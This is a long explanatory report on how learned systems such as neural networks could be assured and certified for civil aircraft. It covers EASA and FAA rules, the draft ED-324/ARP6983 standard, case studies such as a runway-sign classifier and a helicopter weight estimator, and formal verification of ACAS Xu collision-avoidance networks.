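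Hoeffding's inequality also doesn't help if conditions in service differ from those in the test. Brat argues that for tasks such as runway identification, one can't assume that images in service will be statistically the same as the training and test data. His group built test sets that were increasingly unlike the training set to find how far conditions could change before the network's performance dropped. This gives no guarantee, but it can reveal a network that does well only on familiar scenes.

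### Why bounds from learning theory are too loose

The Hoeffding calculation needs a large set of images that played no part in training. Statistical learning theory offers another kind of bound, which limits the gap between a model's error on its own training data and its error on new data. One version depends on the VC dimension, *d*, the largest number of inputs that models of a given family could sort into two classes in every possible way. With *N* training examples, the gap is at most:

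√((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N)

A more flexible model can memorise its training data more easily, so the bound grows with *d*. For neural networks, *d* tends to grow with the number of weights, and image networks often have millions of weights. If *d* is 1 million, the bound is 55 percentage points even with 10 million training images. The bound therefore allows a network with no errors in training to be wrong on half of all new images. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 120 billion images.

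Real networks usually do much better than this, because the bound has to hold for even the worst model in the family. The first study by EASA and Daedalean (2020) found that the bounds for large models are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. EASA still requires developers to provide a numerical bound, but for now lets them obtain it from a large test set.

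### Stability and robustness

An average error can hide sudden changes in a network's output from one image to the next. A network is stable if small disturbances, such as camera noise, have little effect on its output, and developers have to verify this across the whole domain. They also have to test robustness in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, with images from outside the domain, and with images designed to fool the network.

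Engineers can sometimes replace such tests with proofs, but EASA regards current methods as limited to local evaluations. A proof about the effect of slightly brightening one picture, for instance, does not cover other pictures. Brat describes a NASA tool called Prophecy that tries to cover more inputs at once. It looks for regions of inputs in which a network seems to behave in a certain way, then tries to prove that the network always behaves that way within them.

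The effect of an error depends on the rest of the system. For the runway finder, the engineers therefore analysed how errors in locating the runway's corners would affect the estimate of the aircraft's position. A one-pixel error changes that estimate more when the runway is distant and small in the image.

### Moving the model to the aircraft's computer

The test results apply to the network on the computers that trained it. Before the network can run on an aircraft, engineers have to remove the parts used only for training, translate the rest into another format and often use less precise numbers. Even changing the order in which the network adds numbers can change the result, and it does a great many additions for every image. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, the total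 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A developer could repeat all the verification on the aircraft's computer, or reproduce the training software's arithmetic exactly, which takes a great deal of effort and works for only one version of that software. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, propose an intermediate approach in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. Engineers write an unambiguous description of the trained model that does not depend on the training software. Programmers build the aircraft's version from that description, and the engineers limit how far its answers may differ from the trained model's.

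Suppose the requirement allows an error of up to 5 pixels in the position of a corner, and the trained network's largest error on the test images is 4 pixels. If the converted network's outputs differ from the trained network's by at most 1 pixel on those images, the converted network also meets the requirement. Valot and colleagues derive similar allowances for average errors and other common measures.

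The description can give only the mathematical formulas, or it can also fix the number format, then the order of every operation, and finally how the processor carries each one out. At that last level of detail, the two versions should give identical answers. A more detailed description takes more work but leaves less room for differences, so the trained network's error can be closer to the permitted limit. In several industrial examples, Valot and colleagues found that the converted models could keep the required properties, even with less precise numbers or on an embedded computer. The comparison uses the test data, so it extends the earlier evidence to the aircraft but adds no evidence about new images.

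Developers can use DO-178C for the code itself much as before, but the hardware can be harder to assure. Graphics processors can run networks quickly, but their timing may be difficult to predict, and EASA notes that existing guidance does not cover some of their features. Daedalean's flight tests used uncertified commercial hardware of this kind, so they did not exercise the second half of the W.

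### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

Engineers, regulators and accident investigators want to know why a network behaves as it does, mainly to find bias and unintended behaviour that tests have missed. For the runway finder, the engineers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. If the map highlights a building beside the runway, the network may have learned to recognise one airport rather than runways in general.

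A saliency map explains only one image, so engineers may never see the map that would reveal a problem. Other methods examine the network as a whole, for example by searching for the images that most strongly activate a particular neuron. EASA presents these methods as illustrations and accepts that the W-shaped process may not make a complex network transparent enough.

A pilot needs a quicker check, so the prototype display shows an enlarged picture of the runway with the corners the network has found. If the corners are in the right place, the guidance should be accurate, and the pilot can see whether they are without knowing anything about neural networks. This works because people can recognise a runway. A pilot couldn't check a network that estimates landing distance in the same way, because it produces only a number.

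The system must also indicate how uncertain its answers are and monitor whether its inputs are still within the domain. The runway finder turns off its guidance if an image appears to be outside the domain or the uncertainty is high. Engineers can later use recorded inputs and outputs to investigate incidents and check whether conditions in service have drifted from those in the training data.

### How far anyone has tried the process

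The W-shaped process came out of the first joint study by EASA and Daedalean, which ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used landing guidance as its example. The second study, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a system that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports that the second study covered what the first had left out, mainly implementation, explainability and the safety assessment of the complete system. For implementation, it mainly requires that a model keep its performance guarantees when it is transferred to the aircraft. It concludes that the two projects investigated every step of the W, and it lists points for further research.

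The studies were meant to define a process, not to measure how many errors it catches. Daedalean also had a commercial interest in a workable route to certification, because it was developing the products used as examples. MLEAP brought in other organisations and produced a practical development pipeline based on the W-shaped process, but it was also meant to find methods that developers could use to meet the objectives.

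The runway finder is also only a partial trial. EASA included such examples to test whether its objectives were practical, and did not expect each example to meet all of them. The reports on the runway finder did not set out complete requirements for the system or the network, although EASA says these would be central to a real assessment.

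## What do the current rules allow?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a binding rule specifically for certifying learned systems on aircraft. A manufacturer can still apply to certify one, but it has to satisfy the ordinary rules, including the ban on catastrophic single failures, and agree with the regulator on a means of compliance for that project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, at level C or lower. The FAA wants to begin with narrow, less critical functions, such as level D software that advises the pilot.

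Of the six main documents that bear on learned systems, only one is law, and three are still proposals or drafts:

| Document | What it is | Latest stage | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 108 | Law | Extended in July 2026 | Binds the European Commission when it adopts aviation rules |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed EASA specifications | Comments closed in March 2026 | None yet |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Published in March 2024 | None, but EASA draws on it when it sets terms for a project |
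| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Comments closed in August 2026 | None |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Due on 31 December 2026 | None unless regulators recognise it |
| FAA AI roadmap | Strategy | Published in August 2024 | None |

### European law and EASA's proposal

The AI Act, a 2024 law on AI in all sectors, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. Aircraft manufacturers don't have to meet these requirements directly. *Article 108* requires the Commission to take them into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, which gives it room to adapt them to aviation.

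Article 108 originally covered airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. In July 2026, a law extended the duty to seven more articles of the EU's aviation regulation, on aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The law's preamble, quoted in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, describes this as a "technical correction" that leaves the existing aviation authorities in charge.

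The same law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows what counts as a safety function. An AI system has one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant solely to assist users or optimise performance has no safety function. Aviation's assurance levels depend on what a failure could cause, whatever the software's purpose. A learned system that only saves fuel may therefore have no safety function under the AI Act and still need an assurance level.

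EASA is writing the aviation rules for AI in two steps. It published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the AI Act. These specifications are generic, and a second proposal is meant to connect them to the rules for particular activities. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and other sets of rules to amend, from aircraft certification to ground handling.

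EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026, according to *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (Avionics and Testing Innovations). In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the second proposal had not been published and that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first. Meanwhile, EASA uses special conditions, which are extra requirements for novel features, and certification review items, which record how it and the applicant settle a question.

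In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not allow learning in service. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. They must define measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations once the system is in use.

Some pilots want stricter limits. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand how they reach their outputs. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks of useful size. The runway finder would be among them, because a pilot can check its output but can't understand how the network produced it.

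### The AI levels

EASA has a separate scale for authority, the AI level, which runs from 0 to 3 and describes how people and the AI system divide the work. The table follows the definitions in EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, with illustrative examples.

| AI level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | A program that filters sensor recordings before storage |
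| 1 | The AI helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | The runway finder |
| 2 | The AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system that flies an approach while the pilot watches and can take over |
| 3 | The AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone that flies its route alone |

A system can have a low AI level and a high assurance level, or the reverse. If a neural network calculated the airspeed on the pilots' screens, it would be at AI level 1, because the pilots would make every decision. But an unnoticed error on approach could be catastrophic, so the software would need assurance level A. A system that adjusts ordinary cabin lighting without asking anyone could be at AI level 3 and need only assurance level D.

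NPA 2025-07 covers AI level 1 systems, which assist people, and level 2 systems, which cooperate with them. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA did not expect to approve any level 2 system before 2035. He gave the same date for level 3A, where people can still override the AI, and 2050 for level 3B, where they can't.

EASA's conference paper proposes a different test for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need its own approval. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without such checks, the developer should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Engineers could therefore have more freedom to use AI to draft software than to put the AI on the aircraft.

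### What Issue 03 would add

The 2024 concept paper, which is the basis for EASA's rulemaking, covers systems only up to AI level 2 and mainly addresses supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples labelled with the right answers. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced it as the last concept paper planned under the current AI roadmap. In early December, EASA still listed it as a proposal.

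Issue 03 adds symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. For example, a program might fly thousands of simulated approaches and receive a higher score for smoother landings. Reinforcement learning has no labelled right answers to check, so a lot depends on whether the score rewards the right behaviour and whether the simulator resembles real flight.

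The paper also covers AI level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation. At this level, the person responsible may be somewhere else or not present at all, which is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. mefby.vercel.app's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the opening chapters, describes two answers. A person could supervise remotely and step in when the system raises an alert, or an independent system could oversee it. With the second option, somebody would also have to assure the overseeing system.

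According to the same post, Issue 03 also proposes a credit for "net safety benefit". If a developer shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could let the developer build it to one assurance level below what its worst failure would normally require. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or lower a system below a set minimum, and an EASA board would decide each case.

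Suppose a learned system warns pilots of small aircraft, who previously had only their eyes, about other aircraft on a collision course. If the system misses one aircraft in ten, it still warns of the other nine, some of which the pilots would not have seen. Conventional certification is based on the harm a failure could do and gives no credit for those warnings. If the worst failure were hazardous, the new credit could reduce the required level from B to C. That might bring the system within EASA's limit, depending on whether the agency applies the limit before or after the credit.

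But the benefit depends on how pilots behave. EASA's conference paper warns that people may trust an AI system too much. If pilots look out of the window less because they expect a warning, and the system fails to give one, they are worse off than they would be without it. A trial with pilots who are new to the system could therefore overestimate the benefit, much as Boeing's assumptions about pilots led it to underestimate the danger of MCAS.

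The credit would also be a notable change of approach, since Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has so far refused to lower a learned component's assurance level just because the component is a small part of a larger system.

### The draft standard

The joint committee's planned standard, ED-324/ARP6983, would cover equipment for air traffic control and for aircraft, crewed or uncrewed. It would fit between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware, which would otherwise stay as they are.

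The draft standard *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) applies to a machine-learning constituent, which is one or more trained models plus the processing of their inputs and outputs. The models must be frozen and trained by supervised learning. Engineers still carry out the usual functional hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if the resulting level is A or B.

The first edition leaves out information security and human factors, although an attacker could exploit a weakness that ordinary tests miss, and EASA acknowledges in its conference paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". By August 2025 the committee had approved subgroups on both subjects, which are preparing separate reports to assess the concerns, due at the end of 2026.

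Publication has taken longer than planned. SAE International's first ballot closed on 7 April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. But in October 2026, the committee's EUROCAE web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

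The delay matters to EASA, which wants the standard in time to support its rulemaking. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will recognise the standard only if it also continues to cover both aircraft and air traffic control, keeps its full technical scope, and reflects a wide range of industry practice.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's strategy is to learn from particular projects before it writes general rules. The agency released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in August 2024. When it presented the roadmap to its research advisers, its guiding principles included using as much existing regulation as possible (FAA, 2024). New methods are for cases where the existing ones are clearly insufficient.

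A company with such a case can ask for an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and the applicant record how to resolve a question that existing guidance doesn't settle. The agreement with Collins Aerospace on a network that recommends cruising altitudes is an issue paper. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA planned to tell applicants to disclose any use of AI early and that it would take part in AI projects directly because they are novel, whereas it lacked early, direct involvement with MCAS.

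The roadmap distinguishes between "learned" AI, which does not change in operation, and "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. According to a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, learning AI "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance" and so weaken its original safety profile. The FAA plans to approve learned AI first. It holds the system's designers and developers responsible for meeting the requirements, "not the AI itself".

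### Should regulators examine the process or the model?

The FAA took part in the committee's work but thinks that the draft standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. At meetings with industry, it described six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements. For the runway finder, these would be:

- Precision: how closely the network's corners match the labelled ones.
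- Behaviour: what the network does with images inside and outside its domain.
- Expected error: how wrong it is likely to be on new images.
- Confidence: how sure the developer is, statistically, of its performance.
- Sensitivity: how far the corners move when the image changes slightly.
- Data completeness: whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The applicant would then have to show that the deployed system meets each requirement. One reason to favor this approach is that a team can complete every step of a process and still produce a bad network, and reviewers can't tell it's bad by reading its weights.

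EASA argues in its conference paper that a learned model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". Suppose two networks each find the runway in 99% of their test images. One team tested on airports that were not in the training data, while the other put frames from the same videos in both the training and test sets. Only the first result is good evidence of how the network will do at a new airport, and examining the second network would not reveal the mistake. To interpret either score, a regulator has to ask how the team handled the data. The regulator could instead test both networks on its own images, but it would then have to show that those images cover the domain and are labelled correctly.

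The two positions overlap more than the dispute suggests. The FAA's list includes data completeness, even though that concerns the data used to build the model, and EASA requires tests of both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. The committee describes its draft as performance-based too.

The rarer a model's failures have to be, the less tests of the finished model can replace evidence about the process. By the earlier formula, 3,000 hours of testing without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 per hour, the reference figure for minor conditions. Showing that a model meets the target for major conditions would take 300,000 hours, and the target for hazardous conditions would take 30 million. The FAA's approach is therefore most convincing at level D, where its first agreement applies. At levels A and B, tests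 of the model can't provide enough confidence by themselves, and no one has shown that a good process makes up the difference.

If the FAA and EASA continue to ask for different evidence, manufacturers may have to certify the same system twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers would pay for it, warn that this could make learned systems uneconomic. They recommend joint pilot projects and greater use of the existing agreement under which the two regulators accept each other's findings.

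### Why the limits exist, and what would lift them

EASA excludes levels A and B because the industry has little operational experience with machine learning and no accepted way to assure it at those levels. The committee's members had not agreed on anything above level C, and the committee similarly says it stopped there to keep the uncertainties of a new technology from putting the whole product at risk.

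EASA intends to revisit its limits as assurance techniques improve. The FAA plans to expand from simple functions as it gains confidence. It regards experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as good places to gain experience. Bezzecchi and colleagues give no figure for how much experience would be enough.

Experience alone could probably justify level B long before level A. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take ten years to accumulate 30 million hours without a failure, and a thousand years to accumulate enough for the catastrophic target. If engineers replace the model during that time, they may have to start counting again. The blog post on Issue 03 mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real operations to collect data. If nobody acts on its outputs, developers could gather some of these hours without exposing passengers to its mistakes.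 Level A would still need another source of confidence, such as a proof that covers the whole operational design domain.

The restriction to supervised learning looks likely to be lifted first. EASA chose supervised learning because engineers use it widely and understand it better than the alternatives. The committee accepts only offline supervised learning, which it says limits risk, partly by preventing systems from learning in service. Issue 03 already addresses reinforcement learning, and the committee plans to include it in the second edition of its standard. EUROCAE expects to publish an analysis of the gaps by the end of June 2027.

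Accepting reinforcement learning would not remove the ban on learning in service, because a developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it. The committee plans no report on models that continue to learn, and EASA has said only that such learning is not permitted "at this stage".

This ban may be the hardest to lift, because a model that changes is no longer the one the developer tested. If a thousand aircraft each learned from their own routes, they would soon carry a thousand different models, and the hours flown by one would be weaker evidence about the rest. With a frozen model, a developer can still collect data from the whole fleet, retrain it on the ground and test the new version before any aircraft uses it.

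## Which learned aircraft systems have been approved or verified?

As far as is publicly known, neither EASA nor the FAA has finished certifying a learned system for civil aircraft. The closest thing to an approval is the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify one small network at level D. Other teams have worked through much of the process at level C, and researchers have proved mathematical properties of collision-avoidance networks, where an error could be catastrophic. The evidence is strongest where engineers already had another way to calculate the right answer.

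| System | What it does | Assurance level | Network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins cruise-altitude adviser | Suggests an altitude to the pilot | D | "Compact" | FAA agreed a means of compliance |
| Runway-sign classifier | Reads signs, then warns the crew or brakes | C | Two image networks, one with about 40 million weights | Research case study |
| Airbus Helicopters weight estimator | Estimates weight at take-off | C, assumed by its developers | One network with 350 inputs | Tested on aircraft processors |
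| Daedalean traffic detection | Finds other aircraft with a camera | C | Image network | Still in certification in October 2025 |
| ACAS Xu networks | Tell an uncrewed aircraft which way to turn | None assigned, but errors could be catastrophic | 45 networks with about 13,000 weights each | Some properties proved; research prototype |

### A cruise-altitude adviser at level D

The Collins function recommends the best cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. A conventional program can calculate this altitude, but it needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network.

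Collins chose the function because so little depended on it. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, as saying that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". Collins began with a white paper describing the network, its operational design domain, its training data and process, and its test results. After more than a year of work, the FAA recorded the agreed method in an issue paper. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment.

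Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, take the project to show that regulators can certify new machine learning methods under existing processes. That goes a little further than the agreement, which settles what evidence would be enough but still leaves a product to be submitted with that evidence. The case was also easy, because Collins could presumably use the older program to calculate the right answer for as many test flights as it liked.

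### Reading runway signs at level C

An aircraft that taxies past a holding sign without permission may roll onto a runway in front of another aircraft. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes three versions of a system that reads airport signs through a camera. The first only shows the signs to the pilot and needs level D. The second warns the crew or brakes automatically, and needs level C. The third would guide an aircraft that taxies by itself, and would need level B or A.

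The team had already built the first version, and now built the second. They ran two level D networks side by side and added a monitor to compare them, rather than trying to bring a network up to level C. This relied on the principle that two independent components can each have a lower level than the function they share. To make the networks independent, the team used different designs, programming languages and developers, and trained each network on images from a different flight simulator.

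Each network labels the sign and draws a box around it. If the labels differ, or the boxes overlap too little, the monitor marks the output as invalid. It measures overlap by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. The team set the minimum at 0.32 so that the system would still give an answer more than 95% of the time. This minimum is lenient, because two boxes of the same size pass even if one is shifted sideways by half its width, which gives an overlap of 0.33.

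The team analysed 23 objectives for level C. They met 14 directly and covered another four by testing the networks but not the final code. For the remaining five, they argued that the two-network design made up for the missing evidence. These five include traceability and structural coverage, which a neural network can't provide.

The argument therefore depends on how independent the networks are. The team measured how closely the boxes agreed, which does not show how often both networks are wrong together. Fog thick enough to hide a sign from one network would probably hide it from the other, and the two might then agree that there was no sign. One of the data sets had only 552 images, 48 of them with snow. The paper is a case study and reports no ruling by a regulator.

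### Estimating a helicopter's weight

Helicopters have no sensor that measures their weight, so operators add up cautious estimates for the crew, fuel, passengers and cargo. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the weight from how the helicopter behaves during take-off. It receives 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, twice a second for 12.5 seconds. The training data came from Airbus helicopters in service.

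Nobody has a formula that gives the weight from these measurements, so the requirements are statistical. The average error had to be below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight. On 2,110 test samples, the average error was 1.9%, and the team calculated with 99% confidence that the true average was below 2%. For a helicopter with a maximum take-off weight of 10 tonnes, an average error of 1.9% is 190 kilograms.

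A limit on the average error still allows much larger errors on a few take-offs. That may be acceptable for one of the proposed uses, predicting when parts will wear out, because errors partly cancel over many flights. It is more of a problem for the other, improving terrain warnings, because each warning depends on the aircraft's weight on that flight.

The team changed the network to make it easier to verify. In the original design, some intermediate values could grow without limit. They replaced several functions with simpler ones that keep each value within a fixed range, then used a formal method to check that no calculation would exceed the range of its number format. This property is modest, but a test could easily miss a violation.

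They also compiled the network for two aircraft processors in nine configurations. In eight, the outputs on the test data were identical to the trained model's. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies and adds but rounds only once, whereas the trained model rounds twice, so some results differed slightly. A stricter compiler setting removed the difference.

Valot and colleagues call their work a good starting point for certification. The system's planned second model, which detects unfamiliar inputs, is outside the draft industry standard because it learns from unlabelled data and the standard covers only supervised learning.

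### Has EASA granted its first approvals?

In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that the first European approval would likely go to a system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of the runway, and the next to one that detects other aircraft. There is no public sign that EASA has approved a learned version of either.

EASA certified a runway-overrun system for Embraer's E2 airliners in July 2026, but the system doesn't seem to be learned. Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) describes it as an "energy-based" system that calculates landing performance in real time. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions "predictive algorithms", which could equally describe conventional software.

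The traffic detector comes from Daedalean, the company behind the runway finder. It uses a camera to find aircraft, including those that do not broadcast their position. Its expected approval date has slipped several times:

- In May 2023, Daedalean's partner Avidyne was aiming for FAA certification that year, according to Hughes (2023), in *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first*.
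- In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said that the agency's framework would allow a first certification in 2025, as Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported.
- In June 2025, AIN (2025) reported that the regulators had completed two of their four audits of the software, which Daedalean was developing to level C. The company expected certification by the end of the year.
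- In October 2025, AOPA, an American association of pilots and aircraft owners, described the product as still undergoing certification.
- The next date was early 2026, according to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

In September 2026, EASA described AI that assists aircrew as "being explored". That month, Ryan reported on ten AI systems that EASA had selected from 50 submissions for its annual AI conference. One was a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options, but selection for the conference is not approval. EASA could have certified the traffic detector without attracting attention, though that seems unlikely. In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Daedalean's chief executive said that with certification the company would be "practically writing history".

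### ACAS Xu: a table replaced by 45 networks

Airliners carry TCAS II, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. Its planned successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. One of them, ACAS Xu, is for uncrewed aircraft and can also advise turning left or right.

For ACAS X, engineers built a mathematical model of how two aircraft might move, and a computer used it to score every possible advisory in every situation. The system stores these scores in an enormous table instead of relying on rules written by hand. In flight, it looks up the current situation and chooses the advisory with the best score.

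The table is too large for onboard computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full results take up hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table still exceeded 2 gigabytes after engineers reduced it by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. Seven quantities describe each situation: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they are no longer separated in height, and the previous advisory. The researchers trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of five previous advisories and nine values of the time. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 neurons in six layers. Together, the networks contain about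 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each, roughly a thousandth of the size of the reduced table.

The networks do not reproduce the table perfectly, and an error could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University built the solver Reluplex to check for such errors. It tries to find a counterexample:

1. Engineers describe a set of situations and an output that must never occur in them. For example, if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advisory.
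2. The solver turns the network's weighted sums into linear equations. It sets aside, for the moment, the rule that each neuron changes negative values to zero.
3. It finds numbers that satisfy the equations, then looks for neurons that break the rule and repairs them one at a time.
4. If a neuron keeps breaking the rule, the solver considers two cases separately, one in which the neuron is at zero and one in which it is above zero.
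5. If the solver finds numbers that satisfy everything, they describe a situation in which the network gives the forbidden output. If it rules out every case, no such situation exists, and the property is proved.

An engineer could use the solver to check whether the three-neuron landing-distance network gives too short an estimate for any permitted landing. The solver would return an example, such as a landing at 70 tonnes with a 15-knot tailwind.

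Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on only one. The example about an aircraft straight ahead held on all 42 networks they checked. Other properties were false. One required the network to either continue a weak left turn advisory or declare the aircraft clear of conflict when the aircraft were well separated in height. Reluplex found a situation in which the network did neither. Another check ran out of time.

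Later solvers have also found unwanted behaviour in this kind of network. Cofer (2023) describes using the solver Marabou on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Marabou confirmed that an aircraft always turned away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

Each proof covers only the stated property, and ten properties are not a complete specification. Christensen and colleagues point out that researchers have used these methods to guarantee selected properties but not to show that a network agrees with the whole table.

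### Proofs and rounded numbers

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, so rounding makes the network in flight slightly different from the one in the proof. Reluplex also rounded its own calculations, which could have affected its answers.

Rounding can make a proof about a network fail to hold on real hardware. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard studied image classifiers for which a verification tool had proved that small changes to certain pictures could not alter the answer. They found changes within the permitted limits that did alter it when the networks ran on real hardware. Their examples were pictures, not aircraft encounters, but rounding affects any network. In the ninth configuration of the helicopter weight estimator, the choice of compiler setting was enough to change the results.

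Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a property with a margin. Suppose they prove that "clear of conflict" always scores at least 0.01 worse than the best advisory, and that rounding changes any score by at most 0.001. The gap can shrink by no more than 0.002, so the property still holds on the aircraft. They must derive the rounding limit for the particular processor and compiled program, so a new compiler may require a new analysis.

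### How large a network can the tools handle?

Reluplex's computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Newer tools are much faster, but Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for collision avoidance which concluded that no existing tool is both complete and scalable. A complete tool always reaches an answer given enough time. Incomplete tools run faster by using approximations, but sometimes can't determine whether a property holds.

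The size of network a verification tool can handle also depends on the property being checked. Recent benchmarks for the annual competition between verification tools have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the properties checked concern small changes to individual pictures. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of possible encounters, but each network has only about 13,000 weights and five inputs. Image networks have far more inputs: the one in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 numbers.

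Frontier models are much larger than any of these. Their developers often keep the sizes secret, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in 2025, has about a trillion weights. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 75 million times as many as one ACAS Xu network.

### Surrounding a network with simpler software

If engineers can't verify a network well enough, they can limit the harm it does by adding a runtime monitor. This is a simpler, separately assured component that checks the network's output or the state of the aircraft, and overrides the network when something is wrong. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, described the idea at the conference Evans reported on, saying that if a model fails, the aircraft should detect the failure, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode.

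The monitor and the fallback are conventional programs, so developers can apply DO-178C to them in full. If a wrong command from a learned system could be catastrophic, the manufacturer could, under the usual rule for independent components, build the monitor to level A and the network to level C, the highest level that EASA will initially accept for a learned component. Regulators might still refuse to apply that rule to a network, and the manufacturer would have to show that whatever makes the network fail does not also make the monitor fail.

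This makes safety depend mostly on the monitor. If the network gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours, and the limit is once in 10 million hours, the monitor can miss at most one dangerous command in 100,000. It also has to act while the fallback can still recover. When the runway-sign monitor rejects an answer, the system can withhold it because a pilot is looking out of the window. An aircraft without a pilot needs a second way to fly safely from any situation in which the monitor might intervene.

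With a stricter overlap test, the runway-sign system's monitor would catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. Pilots may learn to ignore a system that often switches itself off.

Christensen and colleagues studied a different protection, which they call a safety net. Engineers compare the network with the original table at every entry and, wherever the network is wrong, store the correct answer in a smaller table. If the network is right for 97% of entries, the smaller table needs only the other 3%. In flight, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

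They tried this on simplified, openly available versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. The best networks had three to five layers of about 50 to 100 neurons each and matched at least 97% of the table entries. With the safety net, the horizontal system shrank by a factor of nearly 1,000 and the vertical one by more than 10, and both gave the table's answer at every entry. But the full systems' tables can be up to 10,000 times larger, so the results do not yet show that a safety net for the real ACAS X would fit on an aircraft.

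Checking every entry in the table does not show that the network is right in the situations between entries. If the table has entries for distances of 1,000 and 1,100 metres, the network might still give bad advice at 1,050. For an earlier version of the safety net, researchers divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network was right throughout each one. The safety net stored the table's answer for any box where the proof failed. To keep the work manageable, the researchers fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only one value of the time.

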